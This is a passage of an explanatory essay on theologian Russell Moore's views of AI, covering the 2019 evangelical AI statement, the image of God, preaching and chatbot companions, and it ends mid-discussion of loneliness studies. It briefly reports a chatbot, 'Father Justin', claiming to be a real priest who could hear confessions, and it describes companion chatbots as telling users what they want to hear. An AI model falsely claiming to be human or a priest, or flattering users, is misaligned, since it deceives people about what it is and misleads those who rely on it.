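# Russell Moore on Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity

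## Who is Russell Moore, and how did he come to write about AI?

Russell Moore is an American theologian and columnist who has written and spoken about artificial intelligence on and off since 2007. He writes mainly for evangelicals, Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and the duty to spread the Christian message. His field is ethics, and when he discusses AI, he mostly asks what a human being is and how AI may affect that.

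Moore became dean of the School of Theology at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary at 32, according to Christianity Today (2022), and he also taught Christian ethics there. In one final exam, which he posted as *Robotic Church Membership?* (2007), he asked whether a pastor should baptise a boy with a robot's brain. He later led the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. He left in 2021 and has since spoken for himself and a magazine rather than a denomination. Bowling Green Daily News' *Russell Moore’s departure from Southern Baptist Convention’s leadership prompts questions* (2021) described him as an early critic of Donald Trump who had accused fellow evangelical leaders of "normalizing an awful candidate".

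The magazine is Christianity Today, which the evangelist Billy Graham helped to start in 1956. Christianity Today (2021) announced in May 2021 that it was hiring Moore as a full-time public theologian to lead a new Public Theology Project. He became editor in chief on 1 September 2022 and held the post for three years. In *Good Things on the Way*, his newsletter of 24 September 2025, Moore (2025) told readers that he was handing the job to Marvin Olasky, the former editor of World magazine. He had warned when he took the job that he was "a writer, not a meet-er." Christianity Today's *Marvin Olasky Officially Named Editor in Chief* formally announced the change about two weeks later. Moore is now editor at large and a columnist, and still leads the Public Theology Project.

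Most of what Moore says about AI appears first in his weekly newsletter, *Moore to the Point*, from which Christianity Today adapts essays for its website. He also writes a column in each issue of the magazine, hosts a podcast, *The Russell Moore Show*, and co-hosts *The Bulletin*, the magazine's weekly news podcast. The size of his audience is hard to determine. In September 2025 he wrote of his own show that "we celebrated over a million listens this month", but that figure counts plays rather than people and could be a running total.

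Moore's interest in technology predates chatbots. Conciliar Post's *Stay Human Friends* (2017) recalls a 2014 lecture in which he predicted that technology's effects on ethics would blindside people. Moore (2018) devoted a June podcast episode, *Will there really be sex robots?*, to AI and sexuality. He explained his motive best the next spring in an interview with WORLD Radio, *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*. He said that if someone raises a moral question about a technology before it is everywhere, it sounds like science fiction to people, and once the technology is everywhere, they no longer think of it in moral terms. A pastor who wants to be useful therefore has to speak early and accept sounding odd.

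### The image of God

Nearly everything Moore says about AI rests on the doctrine of the *imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God", which comes from Genesis 1:27, where God creates human beings in his own image. Evangelicals take this to mean that every person has a special and equal worth, which comes from God and does not have to be earned. Because this worth does not depend on ability, someone who cannot hold a job, follow an argument or speak has the same claim on others as someone who can. For the same reason, a computer that outthinks people gains no dignity by doing so, and the people lose none. What exactly in a person bears the image is disputed, and Moore has his own views on it, but the doctrine can be applied to moral questions without settling this. A reader who does not believe in God has no reason to accept the premise, though many secular people believe in equal human worth on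 other grounds.

### The 2019 statement

On 11 April 2019, in Washington, the ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles", which has a preamble and twelve articles. Jason Thacker, the agency's creative director, was the main drafter, according to AI and Faith, a Seattle-based group that brings religious ethics into debates on technology. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that experts in theology, technology, law and medicine helped him, and The Gospel Coalition's *The FAQs* says the work took nine months. Moore sponsored the project, and Thacker later wrote in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that he had begun it "under the leadership of Russell Moore". Moore's name is first on the list of signers, and he presented the document to the press. The statement is good evidence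 of what he was willing to endorse in 2019 but poor evidence of how he argues, which is looser and relies more on stories.

Nearly 70 people signed the ERLC's AI statement, Strode (2019) reported for Baptist Press in *ERLC’s AI statement voices hope, concern*. Most were pastors, seminary professors and heads of evangelical organisations. Tripp Parker, who worked on machine learning at Amazon, was one of the few whose job involved the technology.

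Every article has a paragraph that opens "We affirm", one that opens "We deny", and a list of Bible references. The signers usually concede something in the technology's favor in the affirmation, then limit that concession in the denial. In Article 2, for instance, they affirm AI as a product of the creativity God gave human beings, then deny that its use is "morally neutral" and that it deserves anyone's hope or worship. The ERLC published a short explainer with a highlight from each pair, but the highlights omit the qualifications in the full paragraphs.

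Article 1 uses the doctrine of the image of God to distinguish people from machines. The signers affirm that God gave each human being "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency", and they deny that anyone should assign human worth or agency to a technology.

Article 3, on moral responsibility, drew the best argument. The signers welcome AI as an aid to human reasoning, including moral reasoning, but deny that people "can or should" cede their moral accountability to any AI, now or later. They write that God will judge human beings for their own acts and for those of the tools they make.

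S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical scientist who uses machine learning in medical research at Washington University in St. Louis, called the document disappointing in his Wall Street Journal article *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019). He feared that a rule reserving moral decisions for humans could lead to deaths. In his example, a Tesla is about to hit a pedestrian and must either swerve or not, and the rule might forbid the software that makes the choice. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that Swamidass had confused making a decision with being responsible for it. Bartlett argued that the people who program the car have made the choice ahead of time and remain responsible for it.

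Bartlett is right about the text, since the signers elsewhere accept AI in weapons so long as humans oversee it. But Moore made the point less clear at the launch when, according to Strode's report, he warned of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms". That is a worry about handing over the decision as well as the blame. Neither the signers nor Bartlett settles whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the person in the driver's seat is responsible for the crash.

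In Article 6 the signers confine sex to marriage between a man and a woman, deny that sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI, and condemn the objectification of people that comes with such uses. Some readers asked why the subject was included. Looking back, Thacker granted that it was "not pressing yet" but said he wanted categories ready for when it was. It became pressing fairly soon, and Moore has since devoted a column to AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or lovers. But his complaint is about loneliness, which the 2019 drafters had not thought much about.

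Article 7 describes work as part of God's plan, to be kept in healthy balance with rest. The signers deny that a person's worth can be reduced to their economic contribution, and they reject lives of "pure leisure" even if machines made them affordable. They also say churches must help care for people who lose their jobs. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who founded a technology group, thought this response was far too calm. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he cited a forecast, which he credited to the McKinsey Global Institute, of 11 to 22 per cent unemployment in the United States by 2030. He guessed that an 11 per cent fall in giving could close half the country's churches within a decade, because 57 per cent of them have fewer than 100 members. That guess is steep, but his broader complaint is fair,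 because the signers tell churches to care for the unemployed without considering how the churches themselves will be funded.

In Article 10, the signers ask that the use of AI in war be governed by love of neighbour and the just war tradition, the old Christian rules on when and how to fight. They acknowledge that AI may save lives. They say that any lethal action that depends on AI "must employ human oversight or review", and that human beings bear full moral responsibility for what the systems do. The word "or" means that a review after the lethal action could meet this requirement.

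In Article 11, on public policy, the signers say that the public should help shape the rules and should not leave developers or governments to set the norms. They don't name another body that could set them.

In Article 12, which concerns the future, the signers expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities", a bolder forecast in 2019 than it seems now. They deny that it will ever reach the worth of a human being or make people "more or less human". They write that only God can create life and that Christians need not fear the future because nothing people build can thwart his plan. Swamidass read the line about life as a claim that artificial minds are either impossible or immoral, and asked why the authors would not encourage scientists to find out. A Christian can also be certain that God's purposes will stand and still have good reason to fear what a badly controlled system might do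 to a city. The signers do not discuss the danger of losing control of AI, which takes up a good part of Moore's writing by 2026.

The statement's reception was mostly warm. In Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, called it "a pioneering move" that was stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Parker, who had signed it, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who build AI and wanted a more positive picture of what AI could do. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wanted a wider range of voices. Swamidass made the same complaint, contrasting the statement with the Lausanne Covenant, a landmark evangelical declaration of 1974 that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. Thacker answered that the narrowness was deliberate, because the ERLC never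 claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

Swamidass also objected specifically to Article 8, where the signers call informed consent "requisite" for using personal data. He pointed out that medical researchers can often ethically waive consent, and that a flat religious rule against doing so would hinder work that saves lives. Bartlett did not respond to this objection. The wording looks like a simple drafting mistake by people who were thinking about privacy on social media.

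In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed its own resolution on AI, and the ERLC's 2025 practical guide for churches built on both the statement and the resolution.

### What Moore said at the time

Moore's interviews that spring are livelier than the articles. His most widely repeated line came from the ERLC's press release: "No issues keep me awake at night like those surrounding technology and artificial intelligence." Simmons was still quoting it in early 2020, in *Faith leaders explore ethics, morality of growing artificial intelligence usage in US*, an article for The Alabama Baptist. Moore told WORLD Radio that the church tends to worry about whatever people are debating on Facebook, when Facebook itself is a bigger threat than some of those debates.

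In the same interview, he said that while teaching his sons to drive he had come to think theirs was probably the last generation that would need to learn. He expected transport jobs to go "almost overnight", and thought that unemployment on that scale raises moral and existential questions, "especially for men". His timing was off, since teenagers were still learning to drive in 2026, but his pastoral point that people who lose a job lose more than a wage does not depend on it.

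He also talked about transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. He told WORLD Radio that only the death of Christ, not technology, can mend sin and death. When The Christian Post asked him whether machines could replicate consciousness, he thought the idea flawed and said, "That doesn't worry me," but he was worried about augmented reality and sex robots. He added that Christians in the technology industry had told him they were lonely and that nobody at church could help them think through their projects.

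Later that month, in *AI is OK (Sort of)*, Moore gave his fullest account of what Christians stood to gain from AI. Software could quickly translate the Bible for people who had never had it, and could help train pastors in remote places. An acquaintance's blind father could already access the Bible through a smart speaker. Moore explained that a recording was not enough because a reader of Luke 4, where Jesus preaches from Isaiah, wants to turn back to Isaiah 61 and then to the law of the Jubilee in Leviticus 25, which a voice-controlled program lets a blind man do. Yet Moore held that no algorithm, however clever it becomes, "can ever disciple anyone".

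The post ends with the Exodus story of the Israelites carrying off Egyptian gold as they leave slavery. Christians, Moore wrote, must work out "how to plunder the Egyptians without becoming pharaoh-like ourselves". In his view, they should take AI's benefits and see its dangers early. He ruled out standing in front of AI and yelling "Stop!", writing, "That won't happen." He gave no argument for this claim, though the rest of his advice depends on it.

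### Later pieces

These are his main writings and broadcasts on the subject since then:

- 26 January 2023: *AI Might Teach, But It Can’t Preach*, on ChatGPT and the sermon.
- 17 May 2024: *A New Era of AI Is Here, and the Church Is Not Ready*, after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- 5 February 2025: *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way*, on Elon Musk and the political power of technology owners.
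- July/August 2025: *An Image of God for an Era of AI*, a magazine column on the *imago Dei*.
- 1 October 2025: *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, a podcast interview with the novelist and Orthodox convert.
- Late 2025: a column by Moore on chatbot companions and friendship.
- 18 February 2026: *Moore to the Point 2-18-2026*, a newsletter on how work and calling will change.
- 27 May 2026: *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's formal teaching letter on AI.
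- August 2026: *How to Stop Technology from Rotting Your Brain*, on AI and thinking, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026).
- 16 September 2026: *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, on company heads who warn about their own systems.

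## What does Moore think makes a human being different from a machine?

Moore's fullest answer is "An Image of God for an Era of AI", a column in the July/August 2025 issue of Christianity Today. He thinks that the image of God sets human beings apart, that no single ability amounts to that image, and that Christians should look for its meaning in the person of Jesus. He reran the column in his newsletter, *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* (2025), and a week later a British evangelical newspaper reprinted it as *What must AI do to be saved?* (2025), a question Moore doesn't answer.

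### The boy with a robot's brain

The column opens with an exam question Moore gave his ethics students in December 2007. In the original, which Moore posted online, the student is imagined at age 106, with a great-grandson, Joshua, who is a young pastor. By then, infertile couples can have children engineered partly from corpses and partly from cloned tissue. One of these children, an eleven-year-old named Aidan (spelled "Aiden" in the column), has heard the gospel at the church's summer Bible school and is weeping in Joshua's office. His body is flesh and blood, but his brain is a computer that lets him think for himself and feel the full range of human emotions. He wants to know how to be saved and whether he is "a real boy".

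Joshua and his associate pastor, Caleb, disagree about the boy. Caleb thinks the boy's mind and heart are artificial and that his feelings come from a program. Joshua replies that the boy's heart beats, that he sweats, thinks and chooses, and that he even feels guilty. People have told Joshua all his life to offer the gospel to every repentant sinner, and now he has one in front of him. The student must tell Joshua whether to baptise the boy.

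Moore graded students on their reasoning, not their conclusions. He wanted a dilemma that evangelicals had no stock answer for, so he could see how students combined the Bible, conscience and practical wisdom. He still works this way. In Christianity Today's *The Scenario I Imagined for This Year's Ethics Class Final* (2026), he explains that he keeps complicating a scenario until "I'm not sure I know the answers."

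The 2007 story leans towards yes, however. It ends with Joshua finding the boy's tears on the word "whosoever" in John 3:16, and Moore writes that they "sure look human to him". In the 2025 retelling, Moore leaves out the tears and wonders whether the verse applies "to him—or, should I say, to it?" Perhaps he had grown warier now that chatbots could produce a moving confession on request.

Moore also writes in 2025, "Aiden is here." This is only half true, because a chatbot has no body, and the boy's body was a good part of Joshua's case.

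### From a "what" to a "who"

Moore thinks the church is unready for AI mainly because Christians do not understand well enough what a human being is. He argues that the culture around them reduces a human life to a flow of data, to the point that some technologists hope to live forever by uploading their minds. Christians can answer this with the doctrine of the image of God, but Moore complains that they often explain it just as mechanically, by looking for the "part" of a person that bears the image.

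He considers three candidates for that part. Some Christians point to moral accountability, which other animals lack. Moore agrees that people are accountable but says they are not the only accountable creatures, since Paul writes in 1 Corinthians 6:3 that believers will judge angels. Others point to the ability to form relationships, but Moore asks what that means "when people fall in love with their chatbots".

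Moore finds rationality the most troublesome candidate. The Serpent in Eden is cunning and Paul warns of the Devil's schemes, so in the Bible intelligence has never been exclusive to human beings. Charisma News' *If Space Aliens Are Real, Does That Disprove Christianity?* reports that Moore made a similar point in a video about extraterrestrial life when he led the ERLC, observing that the Bible already includes nonhuman intelligent beings, some of them unfallen. Rationality is also the candidate AI challenges most. Trevor Sutton, a Lutheran pastor who writes on technology, says in WORLD's *Theology and technology* that intelligence has long been "the defining feature of being human".

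Moore writes that after Genesis, the Bible does not define the image of God any further until Paul calls Jesus "the image of the invisible God" in Colossians 1:15. Paul therefore defines it "not as a what or a how but a who". Jesus shared human flesh, suffering and death, and when he told the wind and waves to be still, they obeyed, the way creation was always meant to respond to humanity under God. Moore concludes that being human is not about "stuff" that anyone can weigh or quantify, and that life has a mystery that nobody can upload, download or manipulate by technique.

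In his May 2026 column on the pope's AI letter, Moore put the idea more sharply: "The Logos is not algorithmic." *Logos* is Greek for "word" or "reason", and in the first chapter of John's Gospel it means the divine Word, through whom God made everything and who became a man in Jesus. An algorithm is a set of steps that a machine can carry out without knowing what they are for. In John's opening verses, Moore instead finds communion, because the Word was with God; personality, because the Word was God; and incarnation, because the Word became flesh.

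The line works in a sermon, but it does little to show that people differ from machines. The engineers Moore has in mind make claims about human minds, and someone could agree that God's Word is not an algorithm and still think that human reasoning is one. To rule that out, Moore would have to show that people resemble the Logos in the very way that no program can copy.

### Does the argument work?

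Moore uses counterexamples to reject his three candidates for the image of God. If rationality were the image, every rational being would bear it. The Devil is rational, but Moore assumes that the Devil does not bear the image, so rationality cannot be the image. The argument is valid, but it only refutes the claim that one trait is enough by itself. The image could still be a combination of traits, such as reason, moral accountability and a living body, and neither an angel nor a chatbot has all of those.

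Some Catholics hold a view of this kind. *God and the Question of Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, in Church Life Journal, considers embodied creatures elsewhere in the universe that have reason, and therefore free will. Such creatures would have immortal souls and bear God's image. Angels are rational too, but Catholics traditionally regard them as pure spirits, so Moore's examples of angels and the Devil do not count against a view that requires both reason and a body.

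Moore's objection about chatbots is weaker. When a man falls in love with a chatbot, that is evidence about him, but it doesn't show that the chatbot relates to anyone. People can become attached to things that give nothing back, as children do to stuffed animals. For the objection to work, Moore would have to argue that the chatbot takes part in the relationship, and it is hard to imagine him wanting to.

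Moore's view supports the doctrine's claim that human worth does not depend on ability. If no ability makes up the image of God, a woman with dementia who has forgotten her children's names bears it as fully as she did before. Moore doesn't mention dementia in the column, though the same issue of the magazine had an article by Jen Pollock Michel on the effects of Alzheimer's disease.

Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes a ten-hour contest in which a human worker, Aimé, sorted 12,924 packages, only 192 more than his machine rival, Bob, and ended up with blisters. The writer thinks it is a mistake to cheer for Aimé because he outperformed a machine. Anyone who measures people and machines on the same scale has to defend human worth again each time the machines improve, and they will improve. Moore's view lets Christians avoid that comparison altogether.

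He put this gain at risk in May 2026, when he wrote that the image is "not reducible to one replicable thing" but called intelligence, decision-making and language "necessary aspects of it". This version leaves room for a combination of traits, which makes it easier to defend against the logical objection. But if language is necessary to the image, the woman with dementia would seem to lose the image once she can no longer speak. Moore probably means that these abilities belong to humankind in general, not that each person must always have them. He should have said so, because her dignity depends on which of these he means.

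### Other Christian accounts of the image

Theologians have usually explained the image of God as a capacity people have, a role God gives them or a relationship they are in, and the Bible offers little to settle this old disagreement. Christianity Today's *What Is (Artificial) Intelligence?* quotes the biblical scholar David Clines, who warns that interpreters have found it "all too easy" to read the philosophy of their day into this open-ended phrase. The warning also applies to Moore, since a Christian worried about AI in 2025 would hope to find that the image of God can't be digitised, though that doesn't make him wrong.

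Primeau (2026), in *Logos-Like Machines*, an essay for the Catholic magazine Crisis, mostly treats the image of God as a capacity. He locates it in the rational soul, with its intelligence and freedom, and adds the task of governing and cultivating the world. On this view, people with dementia still bear the image, because the soul keeps its rational nature even when a diseased brain prevents it from reasoning. Moore could therefore have protected people who can no longer reason without giving up on rationality, by placing it in the soul, but he would then have had to rely on something that nobody can observe.

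Other Christians, including many evangelicals, emphasise the role God gives human beings. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes humanity as made in God's image "to represent God's rule and righteous character in the world". It cites Genesis 1:26–28, where God also gives human beings dominion over the other creatures. Moore leaves this account off his list of mistaken answers, and he partly adopts it when he writes that creation should recognise humanity "as signifying the reign of God". He would have done well to spend longer on it, since it comes from the passage where the phrase "image of God" first appears.

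Christ Over All also draws practical advice from this role, telling Christians not to let AI take over leading, mentoring, parenting or shepherding, because God gave those jobs to the bearers of his image. A newborn cannot govern anything, so people who hold this view generally have to say that the role belongs to humanity as a whole.

On the relational view, whose best-known modern defender is the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, human beings bear God's image because he addresses them and they can answer him and one another. Christianity Today includes "the capacity to love" in its short list of historical markers of the image. That wording describes the relationship as an ability, which illness can damage. Illness cannot end the relationship if it depends on God's commitment to the person. Moore's remark about chatbots is, at most, an argument against basing the image on a human skill at relating.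 He seems drawn to the idea of a relationship that depends on God, since near the end of the May 2026 column he dwells on God calling Abraham by name and Abraham answering, "Here I am."

Moore emphasizes that Christ himself is the image of God, an old idea in Christian theology. But Colossians 1:15 is about Jesus, so Moore needs a reason to extend the verse to everyone else, including people who have never heard of Jesus. The most likely reason is that Christ took on human flesh in the Incarnation, so everyone with human flesh shares in what he is. Moore comes close to giving this reason but does not state it.

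### Christians who see a likeness between reason and machines

Primeau also starts from the Logos but is more hopeful about machines. He holds that the Logos shines in the human mind and calls the intellect its mirror. He argues that people made by a creator will themselves create, and that much of what they create imitates nature, as the camera imitates the eye, so they were bound to try to imitate the intellect eventually. He thinks Christian doctrine should lead believers to expect AI and to welcome it, "in theory, at least".

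This view of human craft has a long history. According to a Christianity Today essay on the theology of technology, the fourth-century bishop Basil of Caesarea taught that people are artisans in God's likeness when they join in his work of restoration.

Primeau and Moore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Primeau calls AI a "superficially convincing imitation" of the intellect, grants that pride often drives inventors, and accuses the transhumanist project of "diabolical ambition". He does not suggest that a chatbot has a soul. The writers at Christ Over All are more explicit. They describe AI as made "in the image of the image of God" and insist that it will never have a soul or a conscience. Still, Primeau can explain why AI is often right, which Moore's line about the Logos makes puzzling. If human reason reflects God's reason, it is no surprise that a machine built to imitate human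 reason is often right.

### Transhumanism

In early 2023, Moore talked with the poet and critic Adam Kirsch about the wish to get beyond humanity, in Christianity Today's *Are We Miracle or Machine?*, an episode of *The Russell Moore Show*. Kirsch had just written *The Revolt Against Humanity*, about people who imagine a future without us. Some are antihumanists, who see human beings as the problem, and others are transhumanists. The episode was about whether either group is right, or whether God offers "a better way".

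Moore states his objection to transhumanism most clearly in the 2025 column, where he denies that a person is nothing more than data. Mind uploading depends on that assumption, because a copy of someone's data could not otherwise give that person eternal life. Moore relies on his faith here, as he did in his 2019 remarks on the subject.

Moore could have made an argument that requires no belief in God or mystery. Suppose a hospital scanned a dying man's brain and started the copy while he was still alive. There would be two of them, and the man in the bed would still die. That is a strong reason to doubt that uploading would save him. But it doesn't settle whether the copy would be somebody, which is the harder question in Aiden's case.

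### What should Joshua tell the boy?

Under the other accounts, Joshua would at least know what to look for, though it would be hard to establish. If the image of God is a capacity, he needs to know whether Aiden really reasons and chooses or only appears to. If it is a role, he needs to know whether a manufactured child belongs to the human family, to which God gave that role. If it is a relationship, a boy who prays and longs for God may already have shown him the answer.

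Moore tells Joshua that the image of God is a person and that human life is a mystery, which gives Joshua no way to decide whether Aiden shares in that image. But if the Incarnation matters because Christ took on flesh and blood, then a boy with cloned human flesh has a claim that a chatbot lacks, whatever is in his skull. Moore could have used this reasoning to baptise Aiden and turn the chatbot away. Many Christians would dispute that answer, but it would fit Moore's emphasis on the body.

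Jensen (2026), in *Can a Machine Be One of Us?*, a book review for the Reformed Journal, distinguishes being human from being a person, which would also have helped Moore. To be human, in one sense, is to belong to a biological species, and a computer plainly doesn't. A person is someone who deserves concern and could be a friend. Jensen's example is Rocky, the alien in the film *Project Hail Mary*, whom audiences accept as a person though he is not human. Moore writes that the world is about to ask "what it means to be human at all", but in the column he does not take up the more difficult question of whether an advanced AI could be a person without being human.

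In *Can AI Ever Be Human?*, Paul O'Hara and Steven Umbrello argue that a machine cannot truly have insights, understand, judge or decide. Jensen, who reviewed the book, complains that they mostly address current AI, although their title includes the word "ever". Moore avoids this problem because he does not base human dignity on anything that machines cannot yet do.

Jensen's other criticism is a bigger problem for Moore. Jensen doubts that the book will persuade people who think of the mind as a complicated organic machine, because so many of its arguments depend on a Christian and dualist outlook, in which a person is more than a physical body. But O'Hara and Umbrello at least name particular things they think a machine cannot do, and a sceptic can dispute each one. Moore offers a sceptic only the claim that human life is a mystery, and his column gives no argument for it that doesn't start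 from the Bible.

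## What does he say chatbots do to preaching, friendship and thinking?

Moore rarely denies that chatbots do what people want from them. He grants that a chatbot can write a sound sermon and can seem a better friend than anyone in real life. He still objects to relying on them, for different reasons in preaching, friendship and thinking.

### Preaching

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Moore wrote about Josh Franklin, a New York rabbi who had the chatbot write him a sermon. After delivering it, Franklin told his congregation that someone else had written it and asked them to guess who. They named the late Jonathan Sacks, perhaps the most renowned Jewish preacher of the past 20 years.

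Moore saw no reason why software could not write orthodox, well-argued sermons for pastors every week, in the style of Charles Spurgeon or Joel Osteen if they liked. But he denied that preaching is a way of passing on information. Paul calls himself and his companions "Christ's ambassadors" (2 Corinthians 5:20), and Moore takes this to mean that a congregation hears a word from God through a "fellow redeemed sinner" who has grappled with the text. He compared the listeners to the parents of a soldier missing in action, waiting for the officer at the door to tell them whether their child is alive, news that nobody should send by text or email. He concluded that a chatbot can research, write and perhaps even orate, but it "can't preach".

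He also described his own first sermon, at about 12. His pastor gave him three weeks to prepare and a book of "sermon starters". Moore threw up before and after, and the sermon was awful. But the congregation included people who had taught him in Sunday school and would encourage him however badly he did. He believes something happened that was not in the written sermon, though he admits he can't say what.

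The comparison with the officer doesn't fit the case Moore started from. The parents would hardly mind if a clerk had drafted the officer's message, so long as a person brought it, and Franklin was a person speaking to his own congregation. So the comparison works against a robot in the pulpit, which few churches want, but not against a pastor reading out ChatGPT's work, which is far more likely. Moore's other reason, that a preacher should have grappled with the text, does count against that pastor, and Moore should have emphasized it more.

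The comparison also seems to rule out too much, because requiring life-changing news to come from a person in the room would exclude Billy Graham's televised sermons and Paul's letters to the Corinthians.

Moore discussed this in a May 2024 column, in which he is much less sure of his views. Catholic Answers, which explains and defends Catholic teaching, had launched a chatbot called "Father Justin" to answer questions about doctrine. It claimed to be a real priest who could hear confessions, and it approved of baptising a baby with Gatorade in an emergency. Catholic Answers demoted it to "Justin", a lay theologian. Moore enjoyed the story but would not sneer at the people who made the chatbot. He cited the 19th-century evangelist D. L. Moody, who told a critic that he preferred his own way of evangelising to the critic's way of not doing it.

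An AI expert told Moore that people admit things to a machine that they would never admit to a person. Problem drinkers, for instance, are more honest with a chatbot than with a doctor about how much they drink. The expert thought the same was true of questions about guilt and death, and that people would ask chatbots these questions whatever the church did. This reminded Moore of Nicodemus, who came to Jesus with his questions at night. The expert's point is a serious difficulty for Moore's 2023 column, which treats the presence of a person as the whole point, because someone who is ashamed may be willing to ask only because nobody is there.

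Moore wrote that he was "almost persuaded" to put AI in the same category as the quill Paul wrote with, since human beings design it and God's word has power in any format. He held back mainly because OpenAI's videos of its new model laughing and singing had unsettled him. He cited the philosopher Leon Kass, who wrote of "the wisdom of repugnance". As Moore reads him, Kass thought people should ask where their revulsion comes from rather than treat it as proof, because it is sometimes only habit or fear of the unknown and sometimes a wisdom they cannot fully put into words. Moore asked the question and left it open. He predicted that his amazement at the videos would one day look as quaint as television anchors puzzling over the "@" sign, and his unease could fade in the same way.

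Moore answers that print and broadcasting keep a connection to a person, "however tenuous". Someone who picks up a gospel tract in the street may not know who wrote it, but knows that a human being did. This answer allows for Graham and Paul, but only because Moore no longer requires the human being to be present. One could also reply that there were people behind Father Justin too. To answer that, Moore needs to add that the author of a tract meant what it says, whereas nobody at Catholic Answers meant the advice about Gatorade.

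The technology writer Nicholas Carr told Moore in a 2025 interview, Christianity Today's *Nicholas Carr on AI Doctors and Internet Edgelords*, that communication technology used to carry what people had created. Social media companies then let algorithms choose what each person would see, and now AI creates the content as well.

In the same conversation, Moore said religious leaders keep telling him that Luther had the printing press and Graham had television, so the church must now have AI. He had not yet seen anyone use it for this in a way he found compelling. Christians who build such tools see things differently. In *Abundance or dystopia?*, a November 2026 interview in Christian Daily International, Gloo AI president Steele Billings says that Christians "are called to shape" the technology and that most people don't see the "tidal wave" coming. Billings has a commercial reason to say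 this, because Gloo is a Nasdaq-listed company that provides software and AI tools to churches and large religious charities. He also led development of the company's benchmark for how AI contributes to human well-being.

Moore's expert gives Billings some support, though Billings was not replying to Moore. If people are going to ask chatbots what happens when they die, Christians have good reason to care about the answers. A tool can answer questions about doctrine without preaching, and Moore could accept such a tool without contradicting anything he wrote in 2023.

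### Friendship

Moore is more troubled by chatbot companions than by chatbot sermons. In *Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse* (2025), he argues that people want friendship without friction, an idea he took from an Atlantic article by the journalist Damon Beres. Friends disagree with and misunderstand each other, and Moore thinks intimacy depends on this. A chatbot tells users what they want to hear, so he calls a conversation with one "only an echo of ourselves".

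Moore compares the chatbot user to the idol maker in Isaiah 44, who burns part of a tree to keep warm, carves the rest into a god and prays to it. He stresses that the idol is a failure as well as an offence against God. It has ears but cannot hear, and it seems personal only because its maker deceives himself. The comparison explains self-deception well but the appeal of chatbots less well, because a chatbot, unlike a wooden idol, always answers.

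Moore had used the same passage earlier in 2025 in a more relaxed newsletter, *Cynicism Is Killing Us. Maybe a YouTube Atheist Can Help*. The writer Seth Godin had said that he sometimes thanks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because barking orders at something that seems personal could make him callous. Moore took the point seriously, though he also worried about people who fall in love with chatbots. As for whether anyone should thank a device, he wrote, "I don't know." That is a fair answer, since being polite to a machine may both prevent callousness and feed the illusion that it is a person.

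He was blunter about erotic chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In Christianity Today's *ChatGPT Announces New Erotica Feature* (2025), an interviewer asked Moore whether selling erotic companions was like dealing drugs, and he said yes. He thinks they have all the problems of online pornography "plus an illusion of emotional connection". Pastors had told him of men who said of a chatbot, "She understands me better than my wife does." He urged churches to discuss this without treating it as freakish, because people who expect to be laughed at will keep quiet, and he noted that the New Testament writers mentioned temple prostitution openly. He also described people who had let a chatbot tell them what to do and had begun to suspect that it was only giving back what they expected.

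In May 2026, Moore described a larger pattern that AI companions fit, though he did not name them. Teenagers were having less sex and drinking less, and casinos were emptier. He did not see this as a moral revival, because pornography had replaced sex, solitary cannabis use had replaced the bar and online betting had replaced the poker table. "Vices of connection" had given way to "vices of isolation", which he called even worse. He offers no evidence that one set of vices replaced the other, and the ranking is doubtful, since drunk drivers kill other people and someone smoking alone at home generally does not. But he is right that a fall in the old vices does not prove that people are better or happier.

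### Do companions make people lonelier?

Moore's headline is a prediction that researchers have begun to test. They usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. By convention, an effect of about 0.2 is small.

He seems to be wrong in the very short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, with a stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations among the 54 people who talked to the AI and by 0.24 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. It did not change significantly among those on YouTube, and those who did nothing became lonelier. In a second experiment, with 1,072 people, a daily session with the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. Moore could accept all this, since he never said that chatbots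 feel bad to use, and a stranger in a chat window is a low standard for friendship.

The benefit is harder to find over several weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

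In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less (a coefficient of −0.02 for each). But there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People assigned to personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked (0.03).

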